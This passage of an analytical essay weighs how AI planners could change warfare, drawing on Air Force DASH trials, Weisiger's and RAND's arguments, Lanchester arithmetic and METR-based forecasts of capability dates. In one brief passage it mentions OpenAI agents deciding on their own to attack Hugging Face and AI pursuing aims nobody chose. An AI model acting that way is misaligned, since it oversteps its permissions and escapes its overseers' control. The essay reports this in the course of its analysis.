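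Ohlund also listed reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of the staff knew air operations but had to plan with forces from other services, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also worked with unclassified imitations of their usual networks. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing text so that its software could read them, and a wartime staff would have to repeat that work as the information changed. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching a plan that units can carry out, and he said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

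The headline comparison also compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. The best human crew would presumably have scored above 48%, and the average tool below 97%. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains how the assessors decided whether a plan was viable. Bad weather, which can ruin an air plan, affected the exercise only when the organisers announced its effects by hand.

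Even with these caveats, DASH 3 is good evidence that software can outperform a hurried staff on short problems that require tracking many details, such as fuel, range and timing. Ohlund's team plans to build these tools into a larger command system as separate components, which fits the view of AI as an enabler. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "80% solutions" and a good starting point.

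The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026 with a two-week event that combined tools from the earlier sprints and brought in members of the Space Force (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). The service observed faster decisions and better cooperation between people and software, according to Host (2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In a later sprint, a Space Force officer led the crew and researchers collected data on its workload (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Neither event appears to have led to a published comparison of AI and human plans, so the 2025 figures are still the ones to use.

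### What games leave out

A wargame offers no independent way to tell which decision was right. Payne invented his territory score, so a model that mastered it would have learned his rules, which may or may not resemble those of a real nuclear crisis. Nobody flew the DASH missions either, so the assessors may have approved plans that would have failed against an enemy who guessed them, or rejected plans that would have worked because they were too unusual for the enemy to expect.

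Computers have long beaten people at strategy games with a definite winner. Lamparth and colleagues list Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II. The closest to war is probably Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. An AI system reached human level at it in 2022, and an earlier one was superhuman at a version without communication. But Rivera and colleagues point out that the 2022 system's planning came mainly from a separate algorithm trained by trial and error, rather than from its language model. That method is hard to apply to a war, which happens only once, because the computer has to play the same game many times under fixed rules.

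Prompts also shape what models do. Rivera and colleagues warn that their results probably depend on their wording and should not be taken as a general account of how AI decision-makers behave. Payne's briefing described one of his two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, but it may have been following its part. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. This suggests that the roles do not explain all of the models' behavior, but they may still explain some of it. Encouraging results are also limited by their prompts, because a model that performs well under one set of instructions could perform badly under another, and the staff writing the instructions in a war would be tired and short of time.

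None of the opponents in these studies was fighting for survival, and Payne's models lost nothing when their simulated countries were destroyed. He suggests that AI may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, which could make a model steadier in some crises and much more dangerous in others. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, expects real adversaries to target, manipulate and deceive both AI models and the people using them. She adds that models have proved fragile and prone to inventing facts in wargames that last many turns.

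Human players are not a perfect benchmark either. In a wargame Schneider ran on cyber conflict, players on the brink of nuclear war received a new way of attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. The instructions said its effects were uncertain, but players disregarded this and became more likely to strike first at the enemy's nuclear arsenal. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to rely on the new attack. A model that beat such players would show that it was better than people in a game, where people behave differently than they would in a war.

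No public study has shown an AI beating professional planners over a whole campaign. This is only weak evidence that a current model would lose, because nobody seems to have publicly tested one against a professional staff for the weeks that a serious campaign exercise would take. The longest of the games between models lasted 40 turns and involved no people. The experts who faced the same crisis as GPT-4o made two unconnected moves, and the Air Force's staff had an hour for their problems. Governments may have run longer trials in secret.

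## How much a superhuman planner could change a war

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that if one great power owned a superhuman campaign planner, it would gain less than most people expect. He does not claim to know whether AGI is near, but he accepts that it would probably make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones. He examines the two advantages separately.

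### Better decisions against an opponent who also thinks

Each side in a war tries to be hard to predict. One way is to leave a choice partly to chance, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose a defender has enough reserves to hold only one of two valleys, and the attacker can win only through the other. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attack succeeds half the time, whether a lieutenant or a superintelligence planned it. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, and would still suffer losses when it won.

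Real commanders are less random than a coin. If the defender picks the northern valley 60% of the time and the planner detects this pattern, an attack through the south succeeds 60% of the time. That is a small gain in one battle, but the planner would win the majority of 11 independent battles of this kind about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 battles about 98% of the time. Few wars contain that many separate choices of equal weight, and a defender who kept losing would change habits. Still, Weisiger's first premise limits what a planner can win in one encounter more than what it can win in a long war.

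The premise also takes both sides' options as fixed. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, published by the National Defense University, argues that advantage comes from decisions that push an opponent towards predictable moves and keep it from adapting. In the example, an attacker who first bombed the defender's only road to the southern valley would not need to guess. A planner good at removing options could escape much of Weisiger's limit, unless the defender had built a second road.

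Weisiger's main historical case is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would fall, then drove through the Ardennes while French and British forces moved into the Low Countries. If the Allied generals had understood sooner and sent those forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AGI might have found the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. This is a good argument against expecting certain victory, but an uncertain advantage can still matter. A government choosing between war and peace would care a great deal whether its best plan had a 30% or a 60% chance of working, and would benefit from an honest estimate even if it decided not to fight as a result.

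Weisiger also thinks opponents could look for the planner's weaknesses. Present AI solves hard problems but fails at easy ones, and he expects a military AGI to have similar blind spots, especially when it is new.

Weisiger also argues that in ground combat, modern firepower destroys troops who mass in one place, while defenders spread out, hide, combine different weapons and give up territory to gain time. An AGI that could simulate all this accurately would find the way through with the fewest deaths, but thousands of people might still die. Defenders could use AI too, and he expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to attack.

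### Faster decisions and the supply of weapons

A planner that acts at superhuman speed might direct drone swarms that overwhelm a local defence before people can react. Weisiger replies that every successful weapon attracts countermeasures, as both armies in Ukraine have found with jamming and simple netting. He adds that when two advanced armies fight, they have so much firepower that no system survives for long. An army would therefore have to keep replacing its best equipment, and the rate of replacement would limit what its planner could do.

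Suppose an army has a stockpile of 200,000 drones, receives 3,000 a day and uses 10,000 a day. The stockpile lasts about 29 days. If a faster planner doubles the number of worthwhile targets and the army uses 20,000 drones a day, the stockpile lasts about 12 days. After that, the army can use only the 3,000 drones it receives each day, however fast the planner is. The extra speed helps if the enemy collapses within those 12 days; otherwise, the army has used up its reserve early.

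Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, says that the attackers hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the Iran war, while an Air Force initiative aims at 1,000 an hour. At that pace, the 13,000 or so targets that American forces struck in 38 days would have taken 13 hours. Such speed might have caught missile launchers before they moved, a real military gain, but it would also have required the aircraft and munitions for 38 days of war to be ready on the first day.

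### Nuclear weapons and politics

Nuclear weapons are the most important part of Weisiger's case. He thinks no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear rival as long as the weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one can do intolerable damage. In the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, Fearon reaches the same conclusion. A defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and keep several means of delivery, while the attacker cannot rehearse the strike against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI would make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed power.

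If a state has 200 separately based warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, two will survive on average and the chance of destroying all 200 is about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

That calculation is weakest in assuming independence, because a cyberattack that disabled the enemy's command system might stop every launch at once, or none. This is why writers such as Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks and colleagues discuss hacking as well as better searching. The attacker could test the cyberattack less than any other part of the plan, so its success would depend on a planner's prediction about a network that it had never attacked in earnest. Weisiger's conclusion is strong if governments demand evidence before risking their cities, but weaker if a government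 trusts its planner as much as the commander in the earlier example trusted his, or fears that its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

Even a decisive victory leaves a political problem. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because no wording will persuade people to act against their core interests, and a population that suspected AGI propaganda might resist harder. He extends this argument to the unlikely case of a nuclear monopoly, noting that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. His evidence comes from governments that wanted to install a friendly regime and then leave, so it applies less to a conqueror with more modest aims, such as seizing an island, or to an AI that did not need the population's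 consent.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay reach a similar conclusion from economics. They treat AI as a machine for prediction, meaning that it uses available data to fill in missing information. When the price of a good falls, people want more of the goods used with it, so cheaper printers increase the demand for ink. Good decisions require data and judgement as well as prediction, where judgement means deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to sacrifice for them. Judgement should therefore become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

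Better targeting software can improve predictions, but somebody still has to decide how bad a mistake would be. For example, software might estimate an 80% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 20% chance that it is a bus. If a commander counts destroying a launcher as a gain of 1 and destroying a bus as a loss of *L*, striking is worthwhile on average if 0.8 is greater than 0.2 × *L*, which means *L* must be below 4. If better software raises the estimate to 95%, striking is worthwhile whenever *L* is below 19, but the commander still has to choose *L*. If the software also finds 500 possible targets a day instead of 20, somebody has to apply that choice 25 times as often.

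Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, restates the argument using the American military's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). Sensors have automated much of the observing and guided weapons much of the acting, and AI now fills gaps in the data. Judgement guides the whole cycle and includes goals, values, morals and meanings. Lindsay thinks it remains as human a function as it was in the Bronze Age. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn", and points out that people in a war are prepared to kill and die for what they want.

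The argument may not hold if AI also supplies judgement, depending on what judgement means. Part of judgement is a skill that a model could learn. Given a thousand past decisions by the same commander, software could estimate his *L* and predict what he would choose about the next vehicle. This kind of judgement would then be another inexpensive prediction, and the commander's judgement would no longer become more valuable as a complement to prediction. The model could do this without caring about buses, so Haugeland's point, even if right, would not be a reason to keep the commander.

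The rest of judgement is harder to learn from records because it involves new choices. By July 2026 American commanders had mostly run out of targets in Iran, and somebody had to decide whether to accept a partial result, escalate or negotiate. Officials disagreed about what the war was for, and a record of their earlier decisions would not settle the disagreement. In such cases a model could list options and forecast consequences, but a government would still have to decide what it wanted. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is well supported here, at least for a planner that serves a state.

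The argument that war needs human judgement applies much less to an AI with aims of its own. Those aims could come from its training, with results that nobody chose. OpenAI's agents decided that Hugging Face was worth attacking without needing a human's judgement. The argument is partly about whose purposes a war ought to serve, and a system could still act on other purposes.

Lindsay would not accept the supposition. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, defining AGI as one system that exceeds people in every area of cognition. But he expects AI to beat people at many specific tasks, as it has at chess and Go. A system could be a superhuman campaign planner without meeting his definition of AGI, so his forecast doesn't quite rule one out. He would presumably reply that campaign planning is not a specific task, because it requires judgement throughout.

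### RAND's four competitions

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach to Lindsay's. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report examines how warfare would change if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. It divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Because the report assumes highly intelligent AI, its findings show which limits would remain.

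#### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to favour larger numbers of cheaper ones. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it to keep a pilot in practice. ScienceBlog reports their estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20.

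To show how numbers offset quality, they use an equation from the First World War, the Lanchester square law. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, supposed that each side loses forces at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If *A* and *B* are the numbers on each side, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which each side's aircraft destroy the other's, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

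Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the fight, so the side whose term (*aA*² or *bB*²) is larger at the start wins. A side's strength is proportional to its effectiveness and to the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

A force of 300 aircraft, each 9 times as effective as the enemy's, would lose to 950 enemy aircraft. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the larger has 950² = 902,500. Only about 304 of the larger force's aircraft would survive, which is the square root of the difference between the two strengths. If each of the 300 cost as much as a J-20 and each of the 950 as much as a Valkyrie, the larger force would also be a third cheaper.

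ScienceBlog misleadingly describes the better jets as killing nine enemies for each one they lose. At that exchange rate, 300 aircraft would destroy 2,700 and win easily. In the equation, the 9 means that each better jet, while it is still flying, destroys enemies nine times as fast as an enemy jet does. The better force loses its advantage as the other side's numbers wear it down.

The factor of 9 comes from a comparison of 1945 fighter aircraft. Burdette and colleagues estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51D, a propeller-driven fighter, and that three times as many P-51Ds would have cancelled it out. They suggest that 9 is probably close to the largest advantage either side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

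#### What planning is worth in aircraft

The same law gives a rough estimate of a planner's value. If better plans multiply the effectiveness of every aircraft in a force by some factor, the enemy can match the gain by multiplying its own numbers by the square root of that factor.

| Gain in effectiveness from better planning | Enemy aircraft of equal quality needed to match 300 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 367 |
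| 2 times | 424 |
| 4 times | 600 |
| 9 times | 900 |
| 100 times | 3,000 |

In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, the best software produced usable plans about twice as often as the staff. If that doubled a force's effectiveness, which is a generous assumption, the software would help as much as having about 41% more aircraft. A country with that much more manufacturing capacity could match that advantage by building more aircraft.

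Planning can also let one side fight the enemy in parts, which the table leaves out. Suppose the side with the 300 better aircraft meets the 950 in two separate groups of 475. The first group has a strength of 475² = 225,625, and defeating it leaves the 300 with 584,375 of their original 810,000. Defeating the second leaves 358,750, or about 200 surviving aircraft. The 300 now win, with the same aircraft on both sides. In general, beating an enemy in *n* equal parts, one after another, has the same effect as making every aircraft *n* times as effective. A planner that could repeatedly arrange such fights would be much more valuable than one that only matched weapons to targets well. It would have to know where the enemy's groups were, and the enemy would try to keep them together.

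#### How well the law fits real battles

The square law assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy at any time. If combat is a series of duels, so that extra aircraft have to wait their turn, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The 300 aircraft then have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and they win with about 194 left. The RAND result therefore depends on how many aircraft can fight at once at least as much as on how good each aircraft is.

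Operations researchers have tested the law against battle records, with mixed results. It closely follows the American casualty figures from Iwo Jima in 1945, but there were no daily records of Japanese losses, which made the test easier to pass. Daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes and at Kursk fit poorly, and neither the square law nor the simpler one is clearly better. The equations leave out terrain, reinforcements, morale and the decision to retreat. They help show why numbers matter, but they aren't reliable enough to predict who would win a war over Taiwan.

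An older RAND exercise reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014), a post on a naval blog, describes a scenario over Taiwan in which every long-range American shot hit and every Chinese shot missed. The Chinese still overwhelmed the American force, because the United States could keep too few aircraft in the air. Lanchester's equations miss this limit, since in them a side that the enemy can't hit never loses. For example, 30 aircraft carrying eight missiles each can destroy at most 240 attackers, and any others get past them. RAND's analysts chose these unrealistic assumptions to show the importance of numbers, not to model a battle, but they also show why a perfect planner with a small force might fail.

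#### Hiding against finding

AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any staff of analysts, which should help the side that is searching. Burdette and colleagues expect hiding to improve as well. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, whereas software could run deceptions continuously.

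Part of their argument is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. This limit is weaker than it sounds because a fast approximate answer is often good enough in practice, though an enemy who understood the method could try to create hard cases on purpose. They also point out that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have.

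Suppose an army has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies 90% of each correctly. The software marks 18 launchers and 18 decoys as real, so half of the strikes are wasted and two launchers survive. At 99% accuracy, about one launcher would survive for every five such attacks. Either result could be excellent for the attacker in a conventional battle, but in a disarming nuclear strike, one surviving launcher could be a catastrophe.

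This matters for Weisiger's case, which depends on nuclear weapons being easier to hide than to find. Burdette and colleagues make a weaker claim. In findings reproduced by Homeland Security Newswire, they say that armed forces can keep the contest between hiding and finding open, but that this will require new investment in deception. A nuclear state that neglected to hide its forces could lose the protection Weisiger counts on. Deception also confuses everyone who relies on the same information. Officials quoted in Tucker's (2026) *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* say the information environment is already much less transparent than it used to be, and they expect AI to make it worse.

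#### Central against local command

Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep using mission command, a mixture of central and local control in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to meet them. A superhuman planner might seem to favour full central control, and cheap autonomous weapons might seem to favour full independence for each unit. The researchers think AI will not remove the main obstacle to either extreme, which is that headquarters and frontline units each know things the other does not.

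*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, illustrates the local use of AI with a fighter called Shevchenko. Software detects heat signatures in a ravine and flags them as a possible artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike while analysts at headquarters are still assessing the wider situation.

If communications were perfect, headquarters could see everything Shevchenko saw and the case for local decisions would weaken. Jamming makes perfect communications unlikely in a war between great powers. A superhuman planner could still reduce the problem if each unit carried its own copy. A unit that had lost contact could then work out fairly well what headquarters would order, given what both had known an hour earlier. Human officers manage this only after years of training together.

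#### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Attackers need to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that defenders have to protect. Burdette and colleagues think AI could eventually reduce attackers' advantage by writing software with fewer flaws. They do not expect defenders to win outright. The AI that monitors a network also becomes a target, and anyone who took control of it would have access to everything it protects.

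According to Homeland Security Newswire, the RAND researchers advise the United States to assume that its enemies will be sophisticated and adaptive, rather than that it will have an unassailable lead in AI. They also think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises best. They grant the actor view's premise about intelligence but end close to the enabler view, focusing on force structure, training and the pace of adoption.

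### How the actor view could answer

Weisiger concedes that cyber operations are where an AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. He points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, although Russia has had strong reason to try in Ukraine, and that an AGI has no reliable way into critical computers that are kept physically disconnected, or air-gapped. But Russia's record reflects the work of human hackers, and air gaps have failed before. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated machines at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably on a portable drive.

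The more serious problem with RAND's optimism is timing. RAND expects AI to help defenders in the long term, once better tools have produced better software. But power stations, ports and railways will keep running old code for years, and an AI that could find its flaws would be useful to an attacker immediately. A state with such a planner might have a great advantage until defenders caught up. Its best chance would be a single, coordinated attack, since defenders usually repair a flaw after someone uses it. Week-long blackouts would not defeat a great power by themselves, but they could decide a short war if an invasion fleet sailed on the first day.

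Faster weapons research could undermine more of Weisiger's premises. He and Burdette and colleagues mostly assume that the two sides have roughly comparable weapons, while Aschenbrenner claims that AI would open a gap of decades, like the one in the Gulf War. RAND's limit of about 9 on quality applies to a sophisticated opponent, and a state that fell 20 years behind would no longer be one. That state would need ten times as many weapons to match a hundredfold gain in effectiveness. The leading state would still have to manufacture the new designs, so resupply would still be a problem. Software is an exception, because an air force can send an improved program to every aircraft it owns within days.

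Rivals could copy the software as well. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models on which those systems are built. An armed force that built its planner on a commercial model would have to assume that the enemy had something similar, and the gain in the table above would then cancel out. The enemy could also use its own copy to predict the planner's likely recommendations, and the only protection would be to choose partly at random, as Weisiger's defender does.

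The last reply concerns coordination. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, when AI changes tactics faster than people can follow. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) forecasts that after 2030 AI will fully control at least the most crucial early engagements. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* adds that fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once already moves faster than unaided people can think, and that AI could keep it coherent.

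None of the three works tests these forecasts in combat, but the Lanchester example shows why coordination could be worth more than speed alone. The attacker can beat 950 aircraft split into two halves without shooting faster, but it has to jam one group's radios, delay its tankers and bring all 300 aircraft to the other group at the right moment. Each of those steps belongs to a different headquarters today. A planner that could do this repeatedly would overturn RAND's result about numbers until the enemy learned to stay together or found a comparable planner. Weisiger's argument is strongest when the enemy has lost its first battles but still has factories, territory or nuclear weapons and decides to go on fighting.

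## How each view turns into a date

Forecasters who name a year for AI's effect on the military balance often don't make clear which event they expect in that year. People easily confuse four events: the first use of a new AI capability in war, its wide integration into an armed force, a shift in the balance between great powers, and one power gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The enabler and actor views differ mostly on how much time separates these events.

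### Four events

| Event | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First military use | Some unit uses the capability in operations | Reached for guided drones and targeting software, but not publicly for AI that plans a whole campaign |
| Wide integration | Most units that could benefit train and fight with it | Not reached, on the public evidence |
| Shift in the military balance | One great power becomes markedly better able to win or deter a war against another | Unknown, because no two great powers have fought each other with AI |
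| Decisive strategic advantage | One power can dominate the others, including those with nuclear weapons | No sign of it |

The events need not happen in this order. A single cyberweapon could shift the balance between two states before either had integrated AI widely, much as the telegraph helped Prussia in 1870 long before armies had electrified. Wide integration could also leave the balance unchanged if both sides integrated AI at the same pace.

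In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the military scholar Ben Zweibelson expects "an immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought once AI exceeds human cognition, so his date for the disruption is nearly the same as his date for the AI. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says AGI could produce strategic surprise, but only after armed forces have integrated its uses into their capabilities. That view puts the surprise later than AGI by the years integration takes.

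### A model of the delay

A simple formula makes the difference explicit. It estimates when one armed force will have integrated a capability widely:

date = *C* + *L*₁/*s*₁ + *L*₂/*s*₂ + *L*₃/*s*₃

*C* is the capability date, the year AI able to do the military task first exists. Each *L* is the number of years one stage of adoption normally takes, and each *s* is the factor by which AI speeds up that stage, which is 1 if AI gives no help. The stages are complementary technology (sensors, data links and software), organisation (doctrine, training and authority) and production (building enough of the weapons).

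As an invented example, suppose the capability arrives in 2028 and the stages normally take 5, 5 and 8 years. That total of 18 years is close to the 15 the US Navy took to integrate radio. With no speed-up, wide integration comes in 2046. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, they take half a year each and the date becomes 2037. If the capability is also software that runs on equipment the force already owns, it skips the eight-year production stage and the date becomes 2029.

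| Assumption about the stages | Capability in 2028 | Capability in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| All at normal speed | 2046 | 2058 |
| Technology and organisation ten times faster | 2037 | 2049 |
| Technology and organisation ten times faster, no production needed | 2029 | 2041 |

A forecaster who expects powerful AI in two years, but expects armed forces to absorb it at their usual pace, arrives at 2046. One who expects powerful AI in fourteen years arrives at an earlier date, 2041, if they also expect AI to do most of the work of absorbing it.

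With these numbers, changing the assumptions about adoption moves the date by 17 years, and changing the capability date moves it by 12. But the whole lag is only 18 years, so faster adoption can't save more than that, while the capability date has no such limit. A forecaster who thought AI that can plan campaigns could arrive at any time between 2028 and 2060 would learn more from narrowing that range than from studying adoption.

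Speed-ups also have diminishing returns. Making a stage of *L* years *s* times faster saves *L*(1 − 1/*s*) years, so making the first two stages ten times faster saves nine years, but going from ten to a hundred times faster saves less than one more. Once AI has shortened the paperwork, production accounts for nearly all of the remaining delay. The most useful thing to know about a proposed military use of AI is therefore often whether it needs new hardware.

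Averaging speed-ups gives dates that are too early. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to make the first two stages ten times faster or to give no help. The average speed-up is 5.5, which would shorten ten years of work on those stages to 1.8 years. But the work would take either one year or ten, which averages 5.5 years.

### Estimating the capability date from METR's trend

Estimates of a capability date usually start from METR's measurements. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed a given share of the time. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to those times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures difficulty in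 human working time, not how long an agent can run unattended. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By November 2026, according to Faisal, the length of task that leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Turning this into a date requires choosing a task length. Suppose that AI able to do the military job in question would need to handle tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times the working week that models can handle now, so at tenfold a year they would get there in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, made a similar calculation and arrived at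 a median of three years to AGI. The post put the pace before 2024 at about threefold a year and predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. At threefold a year, the 50-fold increase would take until about the middle of 2030.

Errors in measuring the level have little effect on the date this method gives. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At tenfold growth a year, models make up a 20% cut in just over a month. A tenfold error in the necessary task length changes the date by only a year.

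METR has had more trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that its enlarged set of tasks was already nearly saturated, and from May its tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses much longer tasks, though its title describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

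Most of the tasks still come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and has found that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Developers train models on problems that a computer can check, and Newsroom America notes that this training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The success of a campaign plan is both, so a trend in software tasks gives at best an earliest date for a capable strategist.

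Naam argues that METR's trend is a poor guide even to software research. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, and if real tasks lengthened as fast as METR's do, a 33-fold gap would delay the date by only a year and a half. But he also claims that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. If it grew threefold a year from 16 minutes, it would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2034. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but the rate affects the date far more than the gap does.

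### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

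In August the AI Futures Project said it no longer wanted to rely on METR's trend because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. It preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times the unaided speed. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With his lower bound for the present speed, 1.04 times, the gain has to rise from 0.04 to 19, and the date moves to the spring of 2030. Unlike a 20% error in the time horizon, uncertainty about the present speed moves the date by two years. Much of the evidence for that speed comes from company employees rating their own.

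The dates changed again on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. In November the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

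The largest reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unpublished models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and said that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

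The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and took out most of what METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

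Lifland and colleagues supported their new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods extend recent trends inside the same one or two companies. Their main model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer, and they could not determine why it was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on the reactions to METR's report, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

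The project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A pause by the companies or an agreement between governments would push back the capability date and everything that follows it. A published year may be either the forecaster's most likely year or the median, and the two can differ. *AI 2027* later added a note saying that 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls later when a forecaster sees a peak in the near future and a long tail of later possibilities.

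### An expert survey with a later date

A larger survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, produced a much later date. The group asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, assuming science continued without disruption.

The survey and the AI Futures Project differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could be good at planning campaigns long before it could do every task of a lawyer or a nurse more cheaply than they can. The survey is also three years old, so the researchers had not seen the models of 2026 or the METR report that changed many other forecasts. But it represents a wider range of people than the November update, whose six authors have concentrated on one model of how AI develops.

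Adding the 18-year lag to capability in 2027 gives 2045, and adding it to capability in 2047 gives 2065. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast by a year or two. This makes little difference to defence planners who expect the normal lag, because ships they order now will still be in service after either date. For someone who expects almost no lag, it moves the event from a few years away to the following year.

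### How much AI might shorten the delay

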